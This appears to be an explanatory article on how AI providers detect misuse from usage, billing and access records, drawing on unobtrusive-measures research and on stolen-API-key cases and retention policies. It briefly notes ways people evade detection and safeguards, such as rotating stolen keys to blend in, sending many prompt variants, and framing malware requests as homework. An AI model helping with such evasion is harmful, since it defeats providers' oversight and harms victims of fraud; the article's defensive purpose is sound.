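# Detecting misuse of AI models from usage logs, billing records and access records

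## How traces of behaviour are read

A trace measure is a way of measuring behaviour from the traces it leaves, without asking or watching the person. Worn stairs show where people walk, rubbish shows what they eat, and a till receipt shows what they bought and when. Social scientists developed a method for reading such traces in the 1960s. Companies that run AI models (providers) now hold many similar traces, because each use of a model creates records of who connected, when, how much text went in and out, and what it cost. Providers can search these records for misuse, meaning use that breaks their rules or the law, such as a thief running up charges on somebody else's account or a fraudster using a model to write thousands of deceptive messages.

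The provider has to infer what people did, and sometimes why, from traces they left while doing something else. Social scientists had catalogued most of the ways this inference can go wrong long before AI usage logs existed.

### The museum floor

A widely repeated example comes from *Unobtrusive Measures* (Webb, Campbell, Schwartz and Sechrest, 1966), the first book to treat such methods systematically. Floor tiles in a museum wear out faster in some places than in others, and the book treats the difference as a sign of which exhibits drew visitors. The exhibit usually named is a display of live hatching chicks at Chicago's Museum of Science and Industry, where the tiles reportedly needed replacing about every six weeks, while tiles elsewhere in the building lasted for years. Mark Selby's exhibition essay *Contrived Observation* notes that the replacement rate serves as the index of wear,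 so wear can be measured from a maintenance schedule.

Tile wear shows only the relative popularity of museum exhibits, not who visited them or why. It is useful because visitors do not know they are supplying data, so they have no reason to walk differently. Researchers call a measure nonreactive when taking it does not change the behaviour being measured. *Unobtrusive Measures for Media Research* (Araujo and Neijens, 2021) quotes the 1966 definition of such measures as ones "that do not require the cooperation of a respondent" and do not contaminate the response. This definition fits museum visitors better than offenders, who may act differently if they know that a provider keeps logs.

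### Wear, deposits and records

An erosion trace, such as tile wear, is measured by how much material people have removed. An accretion trace is something people add, such as litter, fingerprints or nose prints on a display case.

William Rathje, an archaeologist at the University of Arizona, founded the Garbage Project, an accretion study that ran from 1973 to 2005. The sanitation department diverted sampled household rubbish to the university, where Rathje and his students itemised, counted and weighed it. The textbook chapter *Unobtrusive Methods* lists some of their findings. Americans thought nappies and take-out containers were the most common solid waste, but newspaper and building materials were more common. Consumption rose during food shortages, especially when red meat was scarce. People also reported consuming more cottage cheese, high-fibre cereal and skim milk than they did,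 and less bacon, crisps and alcohol.

Receipts, sales figures and official files are traces of behaviour that institutions have already recorded. Webb and colleagues cover such records in two chapters. One is on the "running record", which includes actuarial, political, judicial and other government records, along with the mass media. The other is on "the episodic and private record", which includes sales records and the files of industry and institutions. An AI provider's logs have features of both. They are continuous, like a public register, but a private firm keeps them for its own purposes and decides what goes in and how long it stays.

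Bowen, Greene and Kisida gave participants coupons for free admission to an art museum and used the coupons to track how many came back, so they counted actual returns rather than stated wishes to return (described in Fu, Kannan and Shavelson, 2019, *Direct and Unobtrusive Measures of Informal STEM Education Outcomes*). Records can also support conclusions far removed from the purpose for which they were kept. For example, Blumenstock, Cadamuro and On predicted poverty and wealth in Africa from anonymised mobile phone metadata, which covers facts about calls and messages but not their content (described in Keusch and Kreuter, 2022, *Digital Trace Data*).

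Some traces show how a person went about a task as well as how much of it they did. Fu and colleagues mention a colour-mixing game in which the logged order of students' choices revealed, without anyone asking them about strategy, whether they were working through each problem separately or looking for the general principle behind all of them. A log can show this because it is what Webb and his co-authors termed a series, a body of evidence that accumulates over time. A remnant, by contrast, is one or a few surviving indicators, such as a single footprint, which cannot show a change of habit.

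Businesses were reading traces of their customers' behaviour well before computers made it easy. Selby retells the book's story of an American car dealer who had mechanics note which radio station each car was tuned to when it came in for service, to learn where to advertise. The dealer was already handling the cars, much as an AI provider already handles its logs.

### What is wrong with asking

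The argument for using traces of behaviour is that asking people questions can distort the results. In a passage that Fu and colleagues reprint, Webb and his co-authors complained that interviews and questionnaires "create as well as measure attitudes". These methods draw people into roles they would not otherwise play, and they reach only those who are available and willing. Part of any answer also reflects differences between people that are unrelated to the subject, such as a general tendency to agree. Araujo and Neijens group these problems by whether respondents or researchers cause them. Respondents seek approval, fall into habitual ways of answering, and pick a role to play. Researchers affect answers by their presence, let their instruments drift over time, and sample badly.

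An interview with a suspected fraudster would be subject to all of these biases, and to lying as well. *Unobtrusive Measures* does not call for abolishing interviews, but objects mainly to researchers using them alone. It says that no research method is without bias, and tile wear has biases too. It therefore recommends using several imperfect measures whose faults differ.

Half a century later, not everyone had followed this advice. Fu and her co-authors cite a review of 36 evaluations of science education in informal settings such as museums and clubs. All but one used surveys or interviews, and 30% used nothing else.

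A second measure makes a conclusion more reliable if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose that tile wear indicates the wrong one of two exhibits as the more popular one time in five, and that a guard's headcount also errs one time in five, for unrelated reasons. Both will be wrong one time in 25 and both right 16 times in 25, so when they agree, the chance that they are wrong is 1 in 17, against 1 in 5 for either alone. But if a badly placed sign sends lost visitors to stand in front of one exhibit, it increases both the tile wear and the headcount there, and agreement between the two is much weaker evidence. The same problem arises with two alarms that a provider computes from one log, because any gap in the log affects both.

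### From residue to conclusion

An inference from traces to behaviour can fail at any of several steps. An act leaves traces, and some of them survive. An analyst counts those, compares the count with a baseline, and then tries to rule out other explanations.

Some acts leave more residue than others, a problem Webb and his co-authors called selective deposit. *Unobtrusive Methods* gives the example of a researcher who finds no cleaning products in a household's rubbish and concludes that nobody cleans. The household actually hires cleaners who bring their own supplies and take them away. Because the residue goes into another bin, an analyst who looks only at the household's bin cannot notice the cleaning.

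The next problem is selective survival, which means that some traces last longer than others. In a study reported in the same chapter, Smith and Starcke followed graffiti on the campus of a large American university and found that religious items tended to last longer than those about sexual orientation or school spirit. A visitor who counted everything on the walls one afternoon would overestimate the share of religious writing. The remedy is to find out how long each kind lasts and weight the counts accordingly, or to count new items as they appear. Firms delete computer records on a schedule, and keeping payment data for years but text for only weeks has much the same effect.

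Counting requires a unit, and choosing one involves deciding what the measure is for, as the tile example will show. The count is meaningful only when compared with a baseline, since no number of replaced tiles is large or small by itself.

The analyst must still rule out rival explanations, and the trace alone doesn't show what they are. Treating wear on floor tiles as a measure of popularity assumes that the analyst knows what else wears tiles out, such as leaks, cleaning machines, a faulty batch or deliberate damage. Wear from any cause the analyst overlooks will be counted as popularity.

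Archaeologists have argued about whether surviving traces are ever good enough evidence of what people did. Wylie and Chapman (2015), in *Material evidence*, recount M. A. Smith's pessimistic view in 1955 that there is no necessary link between the surviving record and the activities archaeologists want to know about, and that inferring the activities from the record is "a hopeless task". Optimists replied that the limits lie in the knowledge archaeologists bring to the material, and they began to build and test knowledge of how particular activities produce particular remains. Smith was right that the link is never necessary, but it can still be reliable, and archaeologists can check how reliable it is by watching people carry out an activity and seeing what they leave.

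### A worked example

In an imaginary museum, staff replace the floor tile in front of exhibit A, in a side gallery, 5 times a year. They replace the tile in front of exhibit B, in the corridor to the exit, 8 times a year. Judging by the number of replacements alone, B appears more popular.

But everybody who leaves the building walks past B, whether or not they look at it. The analyst needs to know how fast a tile in each place would wear without an exhibit there, and the closest available comparison is a tile by a blank wall a little further along.

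| | Exhibit A (side gallery) | Exhibit B (exit corridor) |
|---|---|---|
| Replacements a year at the exhibit | 5 | 8 |
| Replacements a year at a blank wall nearby | 1 | 6 |
| Wear left over for the exhibit | 4 | 2 |

After the correction, A accounts for twice as much wear as B, which reverses the ranking. Webb and colleagues discuss corrections and index numbers of this kind in a section of their chapter on physical traces.

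The remainders of 4 at A and 2 at B are uncertain, because subtracting a large baseline leaves a small number that is very sensitive to error. If a leaking pipe, rather than visitors, ruined one of the eight tiles replaced at B, foot traffic accounts for only 7 replacements, and B's remainder drops from 2 to 1. The same accident at A would lower its remainder from 4 to 3. A provider faces the same difficulty with a customer who has heavy legitimate use and perhaps a little misuse. The subtraction also assumes that people heading for the exit step on B's tile as often as on the one by the blank wall. If a crowd around B pushes them to the far side of the corridor, 6 is too much to subtract, and B's remainder should be higher than 2.

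The reading of a trace also depends on the unit being counted. If 50,000 footfalls wear out a museum floor tile, and the tile at exhibit A wears out four times a year and the one at exhibit B twice, then A gets 200,000 footfalls a year and B gets 100,000. Suppose a day's observation shows that visitors to A move around and leave 20 footfalls each on the tile, while visitors to B stand still and leave 5. A then had 10,000 visitors and B had 20,000. B is more popular if popularity means the number of people who stopped, but A is more popular if it means the total time they spent there. Nobody can tell from the tiles which meaning the museum intended.

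Fu and colleagues rank measures by how directly they capture the thing of interest, and point out that the same instrument can be more or less direct depending on the question. Observing visitors is a fairly direct measure of where they go, but a much less direct measure of their intent or motivation. Webb and his co-authors likewise thought physical evidence was best suited to measuring incidence, frequency and attendance. Investigators of misuse often want to know about intent, and counts alone are an indirect measure of it.

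### The basic terms of model access

People use a deployed model, one that is open to users, in two main ways. Some type into a chat page or an app. Others write programs that call the model through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of commands that one program uses to send requests to another. In both cases the user normally has an account, which is the provider's record of one customer. A program identifies its account by sending an API key, a secret string of characters. Anyone who has the key can use the model, and the charges go to the account.

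A request is a single call to the model. Its content includes the prompt, which is the text the user sends, the output, which is the text the model returns, and any files or images. Metadata is everything else about the request, such as its time and length, the account, the model chosen, and the network address of the machine that sent it.

Models process text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of a longer one, and providers commonly charge API customers by the token. If a provider charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a request with 3,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens would cost 0.6 cents plus 0.5 cents, or 1.1 cents. If a program sent 100,000 such requests, the bill would be $1,100.

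Each request can leave traces in three places. The provider's usage log records requests and may hold only metadata or the content as well. The billing record lists charges, credits and the means of payment. The access record shows who connected, from where, and with which login or key. Nearly all of these traces are accretion, meaning material that behaviour leaves behind. A prepaid balance running down is the closest equivalent to erosion, in which behaviour wears something away.

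These records describe accounts and keys rather than people. Araujo and Neijens warn that digital data are often about devices, although one person may use several devices and several people may share one. They add that bots can inflate the figures. Accounts and keys are similarly hard to match to individuals, since a company may give one key to forty engineers and a fraudster may open dozens of accounts. Here, "operator" means the person or organisation behind one or more accounts, as distinct from the accounts themselves.

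### Traces and documents

Many researchers would call everything in these records a trace. One definition that Keusch and Kreuter quote covers any record of activity that someone undertakes through an online information system. Arosio (2021), in *Between digital traces and documentary analysis*, argues for an older and narrower use of the word, in which a trace is what people leave behind while doing something else, without meaning to communicate, and a document is something they make in order to communicate. Footprints left on the lawn after a picnic are traces, while graffiti on the table is a document. (The textbook chapter counts graffiti as accretion, so the boundary is in dispute.) When somebody shops online, the electronic payment leaves traces, while the comment they post about the product is a document.

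Arosio applies the distinction between traces and documents to the maps that running apps draw. A phone may log a route without its owner knowing. A runner may also record a route for private use, post it for friends, or plan it so that the line on the map makes a picture. Arosio classes only the first map as a trace and the other three as documents. Calling the private map a document seems questionable, since its only reader is the runner. Still, the example shows that two files in the same format can need different handling, and that intention is hard to judge from outside. People switch a device on deliberately and then forget that it is recording. They are also increasingly aware that whatever they do online leaves a record, so even the record of a payment is slightly intentional.

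For a provider, the difference between a trace and a document is clearest when comparing the time of a payment with the text of a prompt. The payment time is a trace, while the prompt is closer to a document, although an unusual one, because the user addresses it to a machine and may expect no human to read it. The user still chose the words to get a result, and could have chosen them to disguise the purpose, for example by presenting a request for working malware as a homework exercise. The questions historians ask about a letter therefore apply to it: who wrote this, for whom, and what did they want? A payment time doesn't express a point of view, but it does need context, because a charge at three in the morning may show only that the subscription renews at that hour.

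## Which records an AI provider holds

A firm that uses a model through an API starts leaving records with the provider as soon as it signs up. Someone at the firm enters a name and an email address, perhaps a photo of a passport, and a card number. The firm's programs then connect with a key and send requests containing text. If the provider's software finds something worrying in the text, it adds a flag. The table lists these records in the order they arise.

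| Record | Act that produces it | What it can indicate | What it cannot establish | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Opening an account | Claimed name, contact details, start date | That the details are true | Provider; an employer's administrator, for a work account |
| Identity check | Showing an ID or business papers | That a real person or firm passed the check | Who uses the account afterwards | Verification company; provider when it needs to |
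| Payment | Buying credit or a subscription | Amount spent, means of payment | That the payer is the user | Provider, payment processor, account holder |
| Login and network address | Signing in, or connecting with a key | Time, device, rough location | Which person was at the machine, or where | Provider, or the cloud company that serves the model |
| Request metadata | Each call to the model | Volume, rhythm, choice of model, errors | Purpose | Provider or cloud company; customer, in its usage figures |
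| Content | Writing a prompt, uploading a file, getting an answer | Subject, and often purpose | That the stated purpose is true | Automated systems, a few reviewers, the customer |
| Safety flag | A classifier scoring the content | That the text resembled prohibited use | That it was misuse | Provider's safety staff, sometimes the customer |

A safety flag is the output of a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, here by signs of prohibited use. Providers store flags like records of user activity, but a flag is the provider's interpretation of those records, so it is wrong when the classifier misclassifies a conversation.

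Arosio would call the registration form a document, because the customer fills it in for the provider to read and can lie in it. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), which covers individual users, lists information that people supply, including their name, contact details, date of birth and payment information. Browsers and devices automatically send other details, including the network address, the browser type, the operating system and the time of each request. OpenAI estimates a user's general area from the network address, partly to detect unusual logins.

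OpenAI also keeps audit logs of administrative events in business accounts on its API platform, such as changes to users, API keys and settings. A key created at an odd hour can appear in these logs before anyone uses it to send a request.

Only some accounts go through an identity check. Anthropic may require one when a user tries to use certain capabilities, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, and someone acting for an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Persona, an outside verification company, holds the images. Anthropic can view them on Persona's platform, for instance to review an appeal, but keeps no copies. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* noted that Anthropic gave no specific retention period for the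 images. OpenAI lets an individual verify only one account or organisation, according to its *API Organization Verification*, which makes the check more useful against people with many accounts.

An identity check ties a real person to an account only at the time of the check, so someone else may be using the account later. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case in which criminals stole a company's AI API keys from its software vendors and used one of them for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. The registration, identity and payment records behind that key would all have identified the company whose keys were stolen.

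People outside the provider's safety team can see some of these records too. OpenAI lets the administrator of a business account open a member's conversations. Governments can request records, and Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) separates requests for content from requests for "non-content records", which roughly matches the table's division between content and everything else.

### One account's week

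An invented design firm in Lisbon pays the prices used earlier, $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. These are the daily totals from its usage log, with the key and location from the access record added:

| Day | Key | Location of network address | Answered requests | Input tokens | Output tokens | Failed requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A | Portugal | 410 | 1,230,000 | 205,000 | 3 |
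| Tuesday | A | Portugal | 390 | 1,170,000 | 195,000 | 2 |
| Wednesday | A | Portugal | 420 | 1,260,000 | 210,000 | 4 |
| Thursday | A | Portugal | 380 | 1,140,000 | 190,000 | 2 |
| Friday | A | Portugal | 400 | 1,200,000 | 200,000 | 3 |
| Saturday | B | Netherlands | 6,000 | 6,000,000 | 12,000,000 | 700 |

The invoice has a single line for the week, showing 12 million input tokens and 13 million output tokens for $154, charged to the firm's usual card.

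The account ran up $22 in charges from Monday to Friday and $132, six times as much, on Saturday. The kind of work changed too. Weekday requests had about 3,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, which would suit reading long documents and answering briefly. Saturday requests had 1,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, which looks more like writing at length from short instructions. According to the audit log, somebody created key B at 11:50 p.m. on Friday.

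These rows could have come from a thief who had taken over an employee's login, or from an employee who rented a server in the Netherlands to write 6,000 product descriptions over the weekend. The Dutch address belongs to a machine whose user may have been in Lisbon. The failures are consistent with both explanations, since providers commonly refuse requests from any program that sends them too fast. Anyone who could read the text could probably tell quickly whether it contained product descriptions or phishing emails. Without the text, the provider would have to ask the firm.

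The invoice shows much less. If the month's other three weeks cost $22 each, the monthly bill would be $220 instead of the usual $88. An accountant might notice the increase, but perhaps only weeks later, and the invoice would not show the new key or the Dutch server.

### How long the records last

Providers publish specific retention periods for conversation text and less specific ones for most other records. The periods below come from OpenAI's developer documentation and May 2026 privacy policy, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* (for individuals) and *How long do you store my organization's data?* (for businesses), and Google's *Abuse monitoring*, which gives the Gemini API terms as of February 2026.

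| Record | Ordinary period | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: API content in abuse-monitoring logs | Up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it or to protect against harm |
| OpenAI: ChatGPT conversations | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Longer for safety or legal reasons; no fixed period after a ban |
| OpenAI: payment records | No fixed period | Kept for accounting, disputes and compliance |
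| Anthropic: API content | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years if flagged |
| Anthropic: consumer conversations | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to 2 years if flagged; up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training |
| Anthropic: safety scores of flagged conversations | Up to 7 years | Longer if the law requires it |
| Google: Gemini API prompts, context and outputs | 55 days | |

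Anthropic can keep a flagged conversation's classifier score for up to five years after deleting the text. During that time, an investigator can count the score but cannot check whether the classifier was right.

Unequal retention periods also cause selective survival, as with the campus graffiti. Two months after an event, a provider may still have the API text that its classifier flagged but not the rest, so the surviving text over-represents the kinds of misuse that the classifier already recognises. Even in a known case, some of the text may be deleted before anyone can read it. If the provider had kept the stolen key's requests for only 30 days, somebody would have had to notice the misuse within about nine days of the end of the three-week run to read all of them.

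Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required conversations with its most capable models to be kept for at least 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* now applies this rule to every version of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including the 5.2 versions from November, on every platform that offers them. Most customers noticed no change because Anthropic already kept their text, but the rule affected organisations that had arranged for it to keep nothing. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in cases such as an automated flag, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access.

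### Zero data retention

Zero data retention is a business agreement under which the provider does not store a customer's content after answering. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* points out that it never covered consumer ChatGPT plans.

A provider still keeps a good deal of data under zero retention. OpenAI classes account details, usage statistics and billing information as "system data", separate from customer content, and its audit logs continue. Some API features store content anyway because they cannot work without it. OpenAI also keeps any image that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material. Classifiers can still examine each exchange as it happens. In the Lisbon example, the provider could still have every figure in the log and the invoice, but it could not go back and read Saturday's requests.

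In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026), Anthropic argued that analysing each exchange and then discarding it is not enough to detect sophisticated misuse, which can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts. The company said detection requires storing data long enough that "it can be correlated across time and accounts". Its help page on retention gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI also accepted that harmful intentions often become clear only when several interactions are viewed together.

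The argument is convincing for work split into innocent-looking pieces, because only the text can show how the pieces fit together. It is weaker for stolen credentials, which Anthropic also mentions, because a new key, a new location and a jump in volume all appear in metadata that zero retention can leave in place. Anthropic did not say in the announcement how many cases retention had exposed. Its published cases don't settle the matter either, because all the misuse in its September report, apart from one case of illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs), took place on models that the new rule does not cover.

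Customers had practical objections. Many of the more than 100 companies that Anthropic consulted work in regulated industries, where rules limit who may see privileged legal material, non-public financial information or drug-safety reports. A person at Anthropic who opens a flagged conversation might not be allowed to read it, however careful the company is. Letting another firm hold customer data also means notifying those customers and rewriting contracts. Anthropic had expected resistance. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* quotes an Anthropic risk report that described the requirement as "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention".

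The 30-day minimum is still the default, so the headline of Willing (2026), *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, overstates the change. The article described the September announcement as a retreat after this pushback. Anthropic now lets eligible customers use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications, for a limited time, while it introduces Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. That system lets the customer store the monitoring data in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software examines a rolling window of traffic and sends any flags to the customer. The customer's security team now has to staff the alert queue, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

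OpenAI's equivalent, Private Safety Processing, also keeps the text from the provider's staff, but OpenAI receives a signal giving the type and severity of the suspected activity. A customer has good reason to act on a flag about a thief or a rogue employee, but less reason if its own managers ordered the misuse. OpenAI can use its signal to decide on enforcement in either case, though it cannot check the signal against the text unless the customer agrees to share it.

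OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers when it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. It must first tell the customer in writing, which protects honest customers but also gives anyone misusing the model time to stop.

### Customers behind other companies

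Many businesses reach a model through a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud. The cloud company then has the registration, payment and login records, and the model's developer may know little about the customer. Whether the developer receives the text of requests and responses depends on the customer's settings. *Data retention*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes a mode in which AWS neither stores this text durably nor shares it with the developer. Some models are unavailable in that mode, and customers who want to use them must instruct AWS to retain data and share it with the developer. Google requires customers of Claude Fable 5 to enable sharing with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, while Anthropic says the retained data stays in Google's cloud. These accounts are consistent if Anthropic's systems read the data where Google stores it.

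Google leaves prompt logging off by default for outside developers' models and for the open models it serves. An investigator at one of those developers may have to ask Google for help, and Google may have no logged text to provide.

Providers' records also have a gap when a customer builds its own product on a model. A shop might run a customer-service chatbot for 50,000 people through one API key. The provider sees one account, one payer and the network address of the shop's server. If one shopper gets the chatbot to write scam messages, the provider's records attribute them to the shop. Only the shop can identify the shopper, and only if it keeps its own logs. OpenAI makes customers with zero retention responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies. Those customers have better records of their users than OpenAI does, but making them responsible doesn't guarantee that they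 will enforce the policies.

The developer has no account, payment or request records when someone downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, and runs it on a private machine. So when an operator stops sending requests to a commercial model, the provider can't tell from its logs whether they have given up or are doing the same work on their own computer.

### Legal duties to keep logs and verify users

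Most of the retention periods above are company policy. In the United States, federal law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, which is why OpenAI keeps flagged images even for customers with zero retention. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, but it does not require them to log each customer's requests or check anyone's identity.

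The European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants, to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months. This duty does not yet apply, and it would not cover a general-purpose chat model merely because somebody could misuse it. The EU's data protection law, by contrast, forbids companies to keep personal data for longer than their purpose requires.

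Chinese law requires providers to keep more records. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. American providers usually keep API text for 30 days, although a network log need not contain the text of a conversation. Rules on synthetic content that took effect in January 2023 require providers to verify users' real identities, for example through a phone number or national ID, before letting them publish. The 2023 generative AI measures require a provider that finds a user breaking the law with its service to act against the user, keep the relevant records and report to the authorities.

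## Finding unusual volume, timing and spending

The Lisbon design firm's Saturday stood out because its weekdays were so alike. A provider with many accounts cannot have people read a table for each one. Instead, someone first decides what counts as normal, then software measures how far each account has moved from its normal pattern and sends the largest deviations to an analyst.

### Choosing a baseline

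An account's own past is the obvious baseline. *By the time the invoice arrives, it's too late* (Rosada, 2026) describes a detector used by Rosada's employer, FOTC, which sells and manages Google Cloud services. FOTC runs it on hundreds of customers' billing accounts. The detector compares each day's cost with the account's recent days, and each hour's cost with the usual cost for that hour. It also projects the month's total and compares it with earlier months.

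Measuring usage by the hour can reveal a burst before it becomes expensive, but one large legitimate job can trigger a false alarm. Measuring by the month picks up slow growth that doesn't make any single day look unusual. Many accounts also follow a weekly pattern, so it may be fairer to compare a Saturday with the last eight Saturdays than with the last eight days.

A new account has no history, so the provider has to compare it with similar accounts, such as those of the same age on the same plan. FOTC treats heavy spending by a brand-new account as one of the strongest signs of abuse. Similar accounts can also show whether a change is widespread. If a new model's release doubles spending at most design firms, a doubling at one of them needs no special explanation. The provider can make this comparison more easily than a customer, who sees only its own bill. Similar accounts are a less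 precise baseline than an account's own history, though, because two design firms of the same size may use a model for quite different work.

### Measuring the distance

A common way to measure a departure is to subtract the average of recent days and divide by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary. The trouble is that one extreme day inflates both figures. A sturdier score uses medians, meaning middle values:

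score = (today's spending − median) ÷ (1.4826 × median absolute deviation)

To get the median absolute deviation, the analyst takes each past day's distance from the median and finds the median of those distances. Multiplying the result by 1.4826 puts it on the same scale as the standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve.

Suppose daily spending on a key over seven days was $20, $50, $30, $40, $60, $30 and $50. The median is $40. The distances from the median are $20, $10, $10, $0, $20, $10 and $10, and their median is $10. On the eighth day, spending is $900, which is $860 above the median. The score for that day is 860 divided by 14.826 (10 multiplied by the scaling constant 1.4826), or about 58. Analysts often investigate scores above about 3.

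The average-based score would have worked just as well on that first day, at about 61. But if the key spends another $900 on the ninth day, the seven-day window includes the first $900, and the average-based score drops to 2.3 while the median-based score is still 57.

FOTC ran into this problem during a real theft in July 2026. Its detector, which used the average and standard deviation, scored the first full day at 842 and the second at 1.1, although spending was still far above normal. Engineers tried leaving anomalous days out of the baseline, but the second day scored too low to be excluded and distorted the scores for every later day. They then made each alert keep its severity until the account had been quiet for several days.

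Using medians would only have delayed the problem. In the invented example, by the fifth day of theft, four of the seven days in the window are $900 days, so the median is $900. A longer window delays this further, but it also makes the median adapt more slowly to legitimate growth.

The score also works poorly for accounts with very steady spending. The Lisbon firm's weekday spending had a median of $4.40 and a median absolute deviation of 11 cents, so a $6 day would score about 10. An idle account has a deviation of zero, so calculating its score would mean dividing by zero. FOTC's daily check therefore raises no alarm below a set amount of money.

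A score of 58 is also not a probability. Spending doesn't follow a bell curve, and honest customers often increase their spending sharply. The share of alarms that are false depends on how rare misuse is among all accounts.

### When the jump is honest

Suppose the key's owner had launched an agent, a program that calls a model repeatedly to carry out a task, to process ten years of supplier invoices. The agent could easily spend $900 on its first day, and the score would again be 58.

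One FOTC customer's daily cost jumped like this, to 7.6 times the norm. An account manager asked the customer and learned within about 15 minutes that the cause was a planned model training run. Asking works well when the worry is theft, since a victim wants to know, but the question has to go to a contact the thief does not control. It works badly when the customer is the one misusing the model.

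Other records can narrow down the explanations for unusual usage before anyone asks about it. In April 2026 a small South Korean company was charged about $67,000 for Google's Gemini models, which it had never used in its products. Its post on Google's developer forum, *Unexpected $67k+ Gemini API spike in 19 hours*, describes the unusual activity. The API key dated from 2016 and belonged to an Android app. The traffic peaked at 931 requests a second and came mainly through Dallas, where the company had no servers. It called functions that weren't in the company's code.

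Together, those details are hard to explain innocently, though a legitimate launch of a new agent could account for any one of them. New agents often run on new servers and call new functions, but a developer starting a new project would be more likely to create a new key than to reuse one from a ten-year-old phone app.

The July theft shows that access records can give a warning much earlier than billing records. An intruder used a developer's stolen login from a server in Germany on the evening of July 4. According to Rosada, an automated script then took 3 minutes and 16 seconds to switch on 16 services and create 9 service accounts (logins for programs) and 28 keys. The keys lay unused for twelve days. The billing record would have looked normal during that time, but the log of administrative events already contained a burst of key creation from an unfamiliar place.

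### Stolen keys and sudden bills

Billing records are the most direct evidence when somebody steals a key to use a model for free, because they measure the stolen usage. Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has traced some thefts to resellers, services that pass other people's requests to a model through accounts they control. In some cases attackers had added stolen credentials to a reseller's system within minutes, and the victims' charges reached nearly a million dollars before anyone discovered and contained the theft.

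Small customers have lost sums far out of proportion to their normal use. A three-developer startup in Mexico that usually spent $180 a month ran up $82,314 in two days in February 2026, according to Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky high AI costs for startup*. FOTC describes a company that spent about $500 a month on Google Cloud and received a bill of €500,960 for three days in May. Google sent a warning on the first day, but the first budget alert showed a sum that looked harmless, and the engineers who should have read it were busy at a conference.

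Three further posts on Google's forum give enough detail to show who noticed the misuse first: *Unexpected €54k billing spike in 13 hours*, *Unauthorized Gemini API charges on May 2, 2026 (MXN $40K+)* and *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*. The largest well-documented loss was at METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. An attacker took a key from a researcher's badly secured server in March 2026 and used about $600,000 of credits.

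| Source | Loss | Length of misuse | Who or what noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | About $600,000 in free credits | Three weeks | METR itself |
| Rosada, May 2026 | €500,960 | Three days | Google's alerts, on the first day; the full response began on the fourth |
| Rosada, July 2026 | About $33,900 | Under 19 hours | FOTC's detector, after nearly 15 hours |
| *Unexpected €54k billing spike in 13 hours* | Over €54,000 | 13 hours | Google's alerts, a few hours late |
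| *Unauthorized Gemini API charges on May 2, 2026 (MXN $40K+)* | 40,266 pesos, about $2,000 | A few hours | Google's alerts, which the owner overlooked |
| *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle* | About $6,000 | 40 minutes | Alerts and payment notices the same day; Google suspended the project |

Google's software detected the unusual spending early in several of these cases but did not stop it. The owner in the May 2 case had set a budget of 300 pesos. An alert at 4:51 a.m. reported that spending had passed 150% of that budget. Another at 9:06 reported an actual cost of 40,266 pesos against an expected 316. Both arrived on a holiday weekend, and the budget only triggered alerts, so requests kept going through.

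These posts probably make automatic detection look worse than it is, because people with large unpaid bills have the most reason to write them. In a reply to the May 2 post, another developer reported that usage had jumped by more than 115,000% overnight and that Google had suspended the project. The cost was tiny, and the developer might never have reported the case publicly without an existing thread to reply to.

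Delay in the billing data adds to the losses. When the owners in the €54,000 case reacted, they could see charges of about €28,000, and the rest appeared later. FOTC's first alarm in July likewise showed a fraction of the day's final cost. A provider counts tokens as it processes them, so it should be able to see costs sooner than its customers by calculating them from the request log.

The request log also records attempts that don't appear on the bill. In *Unexpected Gemini API Billing Spike*, a user who had created a key during a Google training session reported a charge of $6,909 for about a month. Whoever had the key had made over a billion requests, averaging nearly 400 a second. Google's systems had refused 99% of them for exceeding the rate limit, and the bill covered only the 1% that succeeded.

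METR did not notice the theft for three weeks, although it lost an average of more than $28,000 a day. It regularly runs large evaluations, and its staff were used to strange rate-limit errors. Its internal dashboard did not show refused requests to all users. Because the developer had given METR the credits for free, there was no bill to question and no natural limit on spending. METR has since added spending alerts where it can and begun monitoring keys for unusual use.

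The attackers in Anthropic's three-week case used the stolen key to break into a French retail chain and probe an identity-checking platform, among other things. Anthropic has not published what the key's owner was charged or who first noticed the misuse. Anthropic also describes a political hacker who ran a month-long campaign using only stolen keys, rotating among them so that the requests blended in with the owners' own. Baselines work poorly against rotation because each owner's usage rises by less.

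### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

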